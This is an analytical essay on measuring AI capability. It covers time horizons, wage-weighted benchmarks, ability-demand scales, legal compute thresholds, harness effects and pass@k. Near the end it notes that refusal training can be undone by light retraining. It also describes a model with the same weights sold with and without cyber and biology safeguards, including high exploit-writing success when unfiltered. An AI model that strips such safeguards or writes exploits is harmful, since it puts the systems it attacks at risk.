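Lewis tests whether we can treat time horizons as amounts of capability. He gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, as 719, an increase of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one new version would have added more capability than all progress in AI from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and concludes that capability can't be a linear function of the horizon.

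METR's figures have changed over time. METR first measured Opus 4.5 with its original set of tasks, and METR (2026) gives the result as 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. On 3 March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models look better than they were. Lewis's 293 matches neither earlier value, so his figures evidently come from Time Horizon 1.1 after the correction. His argument doesn't depend on the revision, since 719 is more than twice any of the three values. But the original interval for Opus 4.5 extends well above 719, so the exact size of the step is very uncertain.

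The argument also applies to anything that keeps doubling, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The problem disappears on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between one minute and 293. Lewis thinks the logarithm is closer to what people mean by capability, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for that person. An exam question that takes a mathematician an hour may take someone else weeks of study, but few people would call the mathematician hundreds of times better at maths.

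For some purposes, however, the large step is real. Suppose a firm's jobs all take ten hours, and an agent's success rate falls with job length as steeply as agent Q's does. An agent with a horizon of 293 minutes would complete 19% of the jobs, and one with a horizon of 719 minutes would complete 59%. This firm would gain more from the one new version than from all the earlier ones combined. Another firm, whose jobs take ten minutes, would see its success rate go from 99.9% to just under 100%. Both firms' figures are correct, so the size of the upgrade depends on which jobs are used to measure it.

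Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises in close to a straight line elsewhere. A system therefore improves much less when its time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 than when it grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Fithian proposes better estimates of time horizons and suggests reading them alongside graphs of how well human time predicts difficulty.

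### Whose hours, and on which tasks

The people whose times METR uses have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without background knowledge of it, as a new employee or freelancer would. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks that came from maintaining its code. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the sample is small and biased.

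An AI system's horizon depends on whom we time, because people differ in what they are good at. A programmer might need one hour to fix a bug and eight to draft a contract, while a lawyer might need the reverse. A system that can fix bugs but not draft contracts would then have a short horizon if we time the programmer and a long one if we time the lawyer. If everyone in the sample were simply twice as slow on every task, all horizons would double, but the order of the systems and the speed of progress would stay the same, as they would after a change of unit from metres to feet.

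A measured time horizon depends heavily on which tasks are used. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. When agents were close to exceeding the range these tasks could measure, METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

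The models did badly on the update's tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A system can therefore complete work that takes a person a week and still fail at a different kind of work that takes an afternoon.

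OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar gap. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's graph greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

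The first part of Naam's argument seems right, at least for anyone who takes a one-week horizon to mean that AI can do a week of ordinary work. METR itself warns against that interpretation. The claim that the gap is growing is harder to establish. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder tasks of the same length, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

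### Work with a price

Prices let us add up different kinds of work. OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) starts with the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. It then selects the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, which gives 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and shipping clerks. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GDPval values each task at the time it takes multiplied by the typical hourly wage.

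In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4. Both figures are shares of tasks, and each occupation has the same number of tasks, so money determines which occupations GDPval includes but not how much each counts in the headline score. Weighting tasks by value instead would make a five-hour legal task at $70 an hour count more than four times as much as a five-hour clerical task at $16.

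The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses actual prices. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animations, architectural plans and video games, with the cost of each. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as being at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. More capable agents have appeared since, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

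GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both presented as measures of economically valuable work, but in results about a month apart, the best score was nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index uses longer projects, many of which involve images, sound or three-dimensional models, while GDPval uses shorter tasks and supplies the relevant files. The category "work that people pay for" is too broad to determine a single score.

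Counting projects and counting dollars can also give very different results. The average project in the Remote Labor Index is priced at about $630, but the median is $200, because a few projects are very expensive. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would earn at most 16% of the money. A client with many small jobs would care about the share of projects completed, while an investor who wants to know how much freelance income AI could replace would care about the share of money earned.

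### The case for money

Lewis ends his post by suggesting that economic measures may be the least bad summary of AI progress, because they come closest to what people care about. We would certainly worry if unemployment doubled, but we may not know whether to worry about an ECI of 300. As Lewis puts it, "the currency for economic value is currency". Someone who pays more for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to her, even if nobody can tell how much more capable the model is.

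Money also combines many people's goals without a panel having to rank them. A translator, a hospital and a games studio each decide what a system is worth for their own purposes, and their payments can be added up. This is an advantage over a benchmark whose designers don't know most users' goals. Payments can also reflect price, speed and reliability, which ECI leaves out.

Time horizons are a poor substitute for such measurements. Lewis points out that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies found that AI changed software engineers' speed by between −20% and +20%. Meanwhile, some engineers stopped writing code by hand, which the horizon graph doesn't show. AI revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, but effects on employment are still hard to see. Economic measures can therefore conflict too, and they tend to show an improvement only after people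 have learned to use it.

A commenter on the post agrees that revenue is a good number, but notes that if the current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Readers can accept the revenue figures without believing this forecast, because a clear unit doesn't make a trend reliable.

We can also value a system without a market by asking people what they would give up for it. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would sacrifice for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This indicates the agents' value to AI researchers, most of whom probably have more uses for them than a nurse does.

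### What money leaves out

Adding up payments gives more weight to people who have more to spend. For example, a bank might pay $10,000 for a system that saves it some paperwork, while a farmer can pay only $20 for one that saves his crop. Both figures accurately measure what each would pay, but the farmer's purpose barely affects the $10,020 total.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give no weight to unpaid work. Parents aren't paid to look after their own children, for example, though a nursery worker would be. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a benchmark of everyday tasks that OpenAI has since made. OpenAI began with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked about 4,000 people what they would like help with. The tasks include finding a kindergarten after a move and planning meals for a parent with diabetes. GPT-6 Astra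 scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Researchers can therefore test unpaid work, but they can't weight it by what people are paid to do it. They could instead use the hours people spend on it, the wage of someone who does similar work, or how much people want help, and each would give a different total.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to what a system can do. Suppose an agent completes ten translation jobs that cost $200 each, and we credit it with $2,000. Once many agents can do these jobs, the price may fall to $20, and we would credit the same work with only $200. If the price of legal work hasn't fallen, an agent that does one $500 legal job now scores higher. A measure based on current prices can therefore fall because AI has become more capable.

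### Conventions and value judgments

Setting GPT-5's score at 150 is a convention, and so is using dollars instead of euros at a fixed exchange rate. Changing either would not affect the order of any two systems or the relative size of any two gains. Replacing METR's human testers would not affect these either, as long as the new group was faster or slower by the same factor on every task.

Other choices depend on what users want and can change which system ranks first. They include the reliability threshold, the tasks, and whether to weight tasks equally, by the hours they take or by what people pay for them. A hospital and a programmer who choose different thresholds do so because they need different things from the system, not because they use different units for the same quantity.

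Epoch AI's choice of a logistic curve affects whether progress appears to have sped up, so it is more than a convention. It isn't a judgment about ends, because it has almost no effect on which model ranks higher and doesn't favour coders over translators. If a government had promised to restrict AI research once progress doubled in speed, a rise from 14 to 21 points a year on the ECI scale wouldn't be enough. On the exponential scale, which makes the same predictions, even a steady 14 ECI points a year would mean that the speed of progress doubled about once a year.

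## Who chooses the tasks, and scales built from task demands

Changing the unit of a capability scale favours nobody, but changing the tasks can favour coders over translators. Several critics of AI testing conclude that no measure of general capability can be neutral. Their arguments differ, but together they amount to this:

1. To call a system intelligent or generally capable is partly to praise it.
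2. Nobody can test a system on everything, so someone has to choose the tasks.
3. No finite set of tasks can stand for general ability, so the choice reflects what the people making it think important.
4. Companies that profit from high scores do much of the testing, and the tests help create the capabilities they report.
5. Therefore the results are value-laden, meaning that political, social or ethical values shape them.

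### Thick concepts

The first premise comes from *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), which argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and also says that it is in a good state.

If they are right, any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that rivals human intelligence, involves a judgment about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. The *Levels of AGI* framework of Morris and colleagues excludes physical tasks such as making coffee. Two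 other researchers wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the two researchers treat arithmetic as less important than translation without explaining why.

These examples are convincing, but they are about the words "intelligence" and "AGI". An evaluator could drop both words and report only how a system did on a list of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this approach deflationary and doubt that people stick to it. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. They also reject a proposed test in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it might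 encourage the development of systems with dangerous goals, which is a concern about what to build and is unrelated to what a capability is.

This shows that Morris and colleagues mixed description with advice, but it doesn't show that everyone has to. If a laboratory reports that its system made the million in 7 out of 20 trials, people who think nobody should have built the system can still accept the figure.

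Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a deeper objection to definitions like Legg and Hutter's, which treat intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has. They argue that intelligence could also include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine that turns everything into paperclips would then be rather unintelligent, however good it is at making them. They are right that leaving this ability out is a choice. But an examiner would need to know which goals are worth pursuing to test it, so anyone who wants a neutral measure has a good reason to leave it out, even if they think it matters.

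### Samples of tasks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* takes its title from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything. The museum has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that supposedly general benchmarks also contain only a limited selection of what they claim to cover. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals for their language-understanding benchmark through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks for reasons such as licensing problems, complicated formats or scores that left too little room for improvement. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures meant to cover the world of objects, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

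A pollster can estimate the opinions of 50 million voters from a sample of a thousand because she can draw the sample at random from a list of voters. These collections of tasks can't be drawn that way, because nobody has a list of all tasks. Even with such a list, we would have to decide whether a task that a million people do every day should be more likely to enter the sample than one that a single person does once. GLUE's tasks were sampled from suggestions by its creators' colleagues, so GLUE represents what those colleagues found interesting.

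Sampling works when the purpose is specific. A translation agency can draw 200 documents at random from last year's orders, and a system's score on them is a fair estimate of how well it would have done on the rest. The paper recommends narrow benchmarks like this one, and methods such as audits and error analysis for broader questions.

### The result and its relevance

Even if people choose tasks according to their values, it doesn't follow that those values affect the results, any more than a doctor's hopes affect a thermometer. In *Constructing Capabilities*, Grill describes how Google presented its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. Under the heading "general", Google reported a score of 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's model.

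Someone who thinks multiple-choice exams are a waste of time can still accept that Gemini Ultra got 90% on MMLU. But she will reject calling that number a score for general capability, because this also claims that the exam covers what matters. The choice of exam then affects whether the claim is true, not only how relevant the score is to her.

Values can also affect the score itself through the answer key. Grill notes that when the people who label test data disagree, developers often ignore the disagreement or treat the majority's opinion as the truth. Suppose five people judge whether a joke is offensive, and three say it is. A system that agrees with the other two is marked wrong. The score then depends on a value judgment, even if everyone knows what the test contains. The answers to a long division test don't depend on such a judgment. So the critics' conclusion is true of some tests,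 and we can identify them by reading the answer key, not by asking why someone chose the test.

The fourth premise is also Grill's. He describes capabilities as "contested constructions", which companies, journalists and influencers shape through tests and demonstrations. A mistake in a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard cut the company's market value by about $100 billion in a day. He also calls capabilities "situated accomplishments", because a result depends on the user and the situation as well as the model. For example, users found that promising a chatbot a tip could improve its answers.

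This claim is right if it means that a system's capability depends on the conditions, which we have allowed for by defining capability as what a system can do under stated conditions. The other reading, that a system has a capability only because people believe it does, is hard to accept, since a program that crashes will crash whatever people believe about it.

Grill cites research showing that the sudden "emergence" of new capabilities in larger models often depends on how researchers score them. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their scores rise steadily if researchers count correct digits, but if researchers count only fully correct answers, the scores are about 3%, 17% and 59%, and the largest model seems to have acquired a new skill.

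Companies also have an interest in which results people see. If a firm runs forty tests and publishes the thirty results it likes best, every published number may be correct and the overall impression still wrong. This is a good argument for independent testing and for publishing every result, but it doesn't show that the numbers are value-laden.

### Grading tasks by their demands

The critics' best point is therefore that people label a score on some tasks as a measure of a general ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) make the most developed attempt to fix this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They grade what each question demands rather than relying on the benchmark's name.

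Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example questions per level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which make it harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth scale records how hard it is to guess the answer. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

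A language model, GPT-4o, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model and each ability, they plotted the share of correct answers at each level of demand and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. At each level, they used only questions whose demands on every other ability were no higher than that level, so that a failure in logic wouldn't simply reflect a lack of chemistry knowledge. The model's score for an ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's largest model scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

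This score depends less on the mix of easy and hard questions than an average does. Meta's model answered 62% of the questions on its natural-science curve correctly. If the researchers had included 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level would have stayed the same, and so would its ability score.

The profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem has a reasoning demand of 2 or less, while the hard OlymMATH problems are around 4, and sometimes 5. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, which demands less reasoning than the easier part of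 OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they measure. They counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions' demand for that ability had an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. By this standard, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning measured knowledge of the applied and social sciences instead. No benchmark measured everything it was meant to and nothing else. The standard is rather strict, since a test made up entirely of level-4 logic problems would fail it for lack of variety, even though it would be a good way to find out whether a system can solve such problems.

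Zhou and colleagues tested whether the demand levels are useful by training a statistical model for each AI model to predict from a question's demand levels whether the AI model would answer it correctly. They scored the predictions by how often a question the AI model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, as does using the AI model's average score for every question. Predictions from the demand levels scored about 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

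These results support the demand levels more directly than the ability scores, because the predictions used each question's demand levels and the model's past answers, without the 18 ability scores. All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the battery has very few good questions above level 4. An ability score above 5 is an extrapolation. It also depends on Zhou and colleagues' choice to pull every curve down to zero at level 20 and give that point half the total weight in the fit.

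### Profiles without weights

A profile of 18 scores doesn't need a total, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give logic relative to chemistry. Suppose system P has an ability of 4.5 in logic and 3 in applied science, and system Q has the reverse. We should choose P for a job that requires level 4 in logic and level 2 in applied science, and Q for a job that requires the opposite. The weights in an index reflect an average user's needs at best, but with a profile each user can supply her own weights by grading her own tasks.

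In a profile, a surplus in one ability also doesn't make up for a shortage in another. P and Q have the same simple average, so that average would give us no reason to prefer either of them for either job.

This approach has two limits. An ability of 4 means that the system solves half of the questions at level 4, so a hospital that needs 99% reliability has to look at the whole curve. A profile also doesn't show whether P or Q is more capable overall. Counting the abilities on which each system leads brings back weights, which now depend on how the researchers divided up the list. Zhou and colleagues have separate scales for the natural, applied and formal sciences but only one for the social sciences and humanities together. In a count of scales, a system that knows physics, engineering and mathematics would beat one that knows history, economics and literature by three to one.

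### Which demands, whose levels and who grades

The list of abilities comes from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Zhou and colleagues wanted abilities that are general, that people can understand, and that many tasks could require separately. They don't claim the list is complete, and it doesn't fully cover navigation, for example. In the supplement, they acknowledge that all such lists are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. If AI systems have an important ability that we have no concept for, it won't be on the list.

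The ADeLe Team, who developed the scales, reply that the initial list isn't very important, because researchers can test which abilities predict a model's success and keep those. Testing has an advantage over arguing about definitions. However, abilities that predict success on exam questions may not predict success at comforting a patient, so someone still has to choose what to predict. Zhou and colleagues included only questions with an objective answer that a language model could check. They left out tasks that have several acceptable answers or need long written ones, and tested only in English. These restrictions make the marking more reliable, but they exclude much of what people use chatbots for.

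A question's level depends on how many people can answer it. About one person in ten can answer a level-2 question, one in a hundred a level-3 question, and one in a thousand a level-4 question. More exactly, the level is the lowest number l for which a random sample of 10^l people will contain at least one correct answer 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues write "highest", but they must mean "lowest", since a larger sample is always more likely to contain someone who knows the answer. On this reading, between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer a level-3 question.

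A task's level depends on which people it is measured against. A question about the rules of cricket might be at level 1 in India and level 4 in Finland. Zhou and colleagues based the levels for knowledge roughly on stages of education, from primary school to graduate school, and say that future work could calibrate them properly. They describe their scores as completely independent of other AI systems, which is an advantage over Epoch AI's index, whose estimates can shift when someone adds a model. The scores still depend on a human population. Equally few people reach level 4 in logic and level 4 in history, but that doesn't make the two levels equally useful, or equally hard for a machine.

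For the same reason, we should be careful with the claim that these are ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. By the rule of thumb, one person in a hundred can answer at level 3, and one in a hundred thousand at level 6. If we used the number of people as the scale, level 6 would be a thousand times as demanding as level 3.

The scores also depend on the battery more than the example of the copied questions suggests, because copying every question equally leaves the mix of questions the same. Suppose a system solves 90% of level-3 logic problems that need little knowledge, but 30% of those that also need level-3 knowledge. Both kinds count towards its logic score, because neither demands more than level 3 of anything. If the battery has equal numbers of each, the system solves 60% at level 3, so its logic score is probably above 3. If nearly all the problems need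 level-3 knowledge, it solves about 30%, and its score is probably below 3. Zhou and colleagues concede that their method depends on how the demands are correlated within the battery.

Finally, someone has to apply the rubrics. Five of the paper's authors graded a sample of 900 questions, three authors per question, and discussed any differences of two levels or more. Their agreement before the discussion averaged 0.83, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Agreement with their final grades averaged 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3, so the grades don't depend much on which strong model assigns them. But the human graders had helped to develop the method, and some of their disagreements came from cultural differences, so a wider panel might agree less.

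### Levels from experts, and generality

The OECD's AI capability scales, published in June 2025, also define levels for several abilities, but experts assign AI systems to the levels. According to the ADeLe Team, this approach is simpler and may suit policymakers, but is less robust than inferring abilities from a model's answers. They are right that a dispute between two experts is harder to settle than one about a curve, since anyone with the data can refit the curve. But experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit an answer key, such as how a system behaves over months of use. Deciding who counts as an expert therefore matters as much for these scales as choosing the tasks does for a benchmark.

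Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop measuring intelligence and measure generality instead. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)],

where f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q determines how likely each task is. This avoids the thick concept, and we don't have to assume that a single hidden ability explains the results. But Q is a set of weights, and changing it can reverse the order of two models, as it did with the oil prospectors Ana and Ben. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which brings back the question of what it should represent.

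They add a second measure because an average doesn't show whether a model fails at easy tasks or hard ones. They plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread of this curve, so a model is more general if its successes are concentrated at the easy end. But suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4. Their formula makes the first eight times as general, although the second can do everything the first can and more. The measure may indicate how predictable a model's failures are, but it can't replace a measure of capability.

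### A legal threshold

A buyer can use a profile without combining its scores into one number, but a regulator may have to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" have extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

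With profiles, we can see how much this leaves open. Suppose the two most advanced models are X, with 6 in logic and 4 in scientific knowledge, and Y, with the reverse. A third model, Z, has 5 in both. If a model has to match the best level in every ability, none of the three qualifies, even though X and Y set those levels. If matching the best level in one ability is enough, X and Y qualify and Z doesn't. If matching the best average is enough, all three qualify.

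The Act starts with a simpler test, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 9 trillion tokens it would take 1.08 × 10^25, just above it, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

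A company can estimate the computation used in training before it trains the model, and nobody has to choose test questions. The definition contains no evaluative term and doesn't favour coders over translators. But computation is an input, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount. As the most advanced models improve, a fixed threshold will also cover models that are further and further behind them.

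The Act therefore only presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider benchmark results, the model's autonomy, how many tasks it can do without further training, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so officials have to weigh them case by case.

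They could avoid some of this by starting from the harms. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the profiles of models and tasks in safety audits and regulatory reviews. For example, a regulator could grade the demands of breaking into a hospital's computer network and apply the extra duties to any model with more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The model's knowledge of history would then matter only if the break-in required it. Choosing the harms and the 10% threshold would be a value judgment, but one that lawmakers are supposed to make.

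## Whether an AI system's capability serves every end equally

A regulator may worry that a model could break into a hospital's network, while the hospital wants the same model to find the network's weak points before an attacker does. Both tasks require the same skill. If capability is a resource like money, that skill should be equally available for either purpose. To test this, we need to separate the abilities a model has from the ones it uses.

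### What trying means for a model

Harding and Sharadin make their requirement that a model would succeed if it "tried" more exact. There must be some conditions under which the model's output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. The model doesn't need intentions or a will to count as trying in this thin sense.

One possible behavioural test is to vary the question and see whether the answer changes only when it should. If a model says that 23 plus 34 is 57, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, but not when we replace "plus" with "the sum of". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original sum right but fails the first check. The test also exposes memorized answers. An expert who has already seen every vase in a test, with its label, shows only that he can recognize those vases. The test is harder to apply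 to translation, where almost any change to the text changes the task.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly affects whether it tries, and a little retraining can bring the harmful behaviour back. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to write hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that the action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a realistic chance of performing it. Anyone who regards capability as a resource needs this requirement, because an ability that nobody can bring out is useless.

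### Two scores on one day

The account refers to "some conditions", and conditions can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from the day of its release, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores are for the same games, but ARC Prize used a different harness for each. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what input it receives.

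In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the history when it gets long. The two headline scores used different amounts of reasoning, but the gap is as large when the amount is the same. At the maximum setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning set to "none".

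OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

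Harding and Sharadin think that a fair comparison looks for the conditions in which each model does best, as long as the model is still doing the task itself. On this view, Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness would understate its capability, as a badly lit room might lower an expert's score. ARC Prize uses that harness to compare companies on the same terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. The higher score is the relevant one for someone who buys Astra with its memory features, and the lower one for someone who wants to compare models without their makers' additions. The two kinds of score should not be mixed, but the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed them, as TNW admits of its own coverage. With both models in the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

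The harness also affects some ends more than others. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning helps in a game with hundreds of moves but not on a single question, where there is no earlier reasoning to keep. Two firms using the same model with different settings can therefore get equally good short answers but very unequal results on long projects.

### Best answers and typical answers

In Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, we find a rival to the idea of looking for the best conditions. They argue that a score becomes evidence of capability only with a theory of what capability is. One version of their model is

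φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + ε_i,

where φ_i is the observed result on question i and θ_i is the underlying ability. The next three terms are systematic shifts due to the wording x_i, the settings h and the context c, and ε_i is random error. When they study wording, they assume that its effects average out to zero over all the natural ways to ask a question. Capability is then what a model does on average over those wordings, but most benchmarks use only one.

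Suppose model X scores 90% with one of four common prompt wordings and 50% with the others, while Y scores 75% with all four. X has the higher top score, but Y has the higher average, 75% to 60%. A specialist who has learned the right wording should choose X, and a casual user should choose Y.

The number of attempts matters in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calls a model's success rate on a single attempt its accuracy, and uses "capability" for its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. If the chance on one attempt is p, this is

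1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving each problem. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves twice as many on average. With ten attempts, the first still solves 60%, but the second solves about 97%. The second model is better for a mathematician who has a program that checks proofs, because she can discard the failed attempts. But the first is better for a tourist who needs a translation from a language he can't read, because he can't tell which attempts are correct.

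Small reversals of this kind occur in real results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a benchmark of 108 office tasks, each tried three times. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at least once on 88.0% of the tasks, compared with 87.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 succeeded all three times on 73.1%, compared with 71.3% for Opus 4.8. These gaps are one task and two tasks, so they may be due to chance.

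### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. It gives approved users Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. These users are currently certain organizations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

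In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts. A Fable customer who asked for the same thing would normally get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. The safeguards triggered so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company considers Fable nearly identical to Opus 4.8 in its performance on such tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the previous version, Fable 5, which handed over certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities into another model.

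In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a perfect filter masks an ability without removing it. The model can still write the exploit, but the model and filter together can't. Anthropic tests both. It tests Mythos without safeguards to learn how dangerous the underlying model is, and Fable to learn what the public will experience. Both tests are reasonable, but a buyer who reads a Mythos score as a description of Fable will overestimate how much Fable can help with work that looks like hacking.

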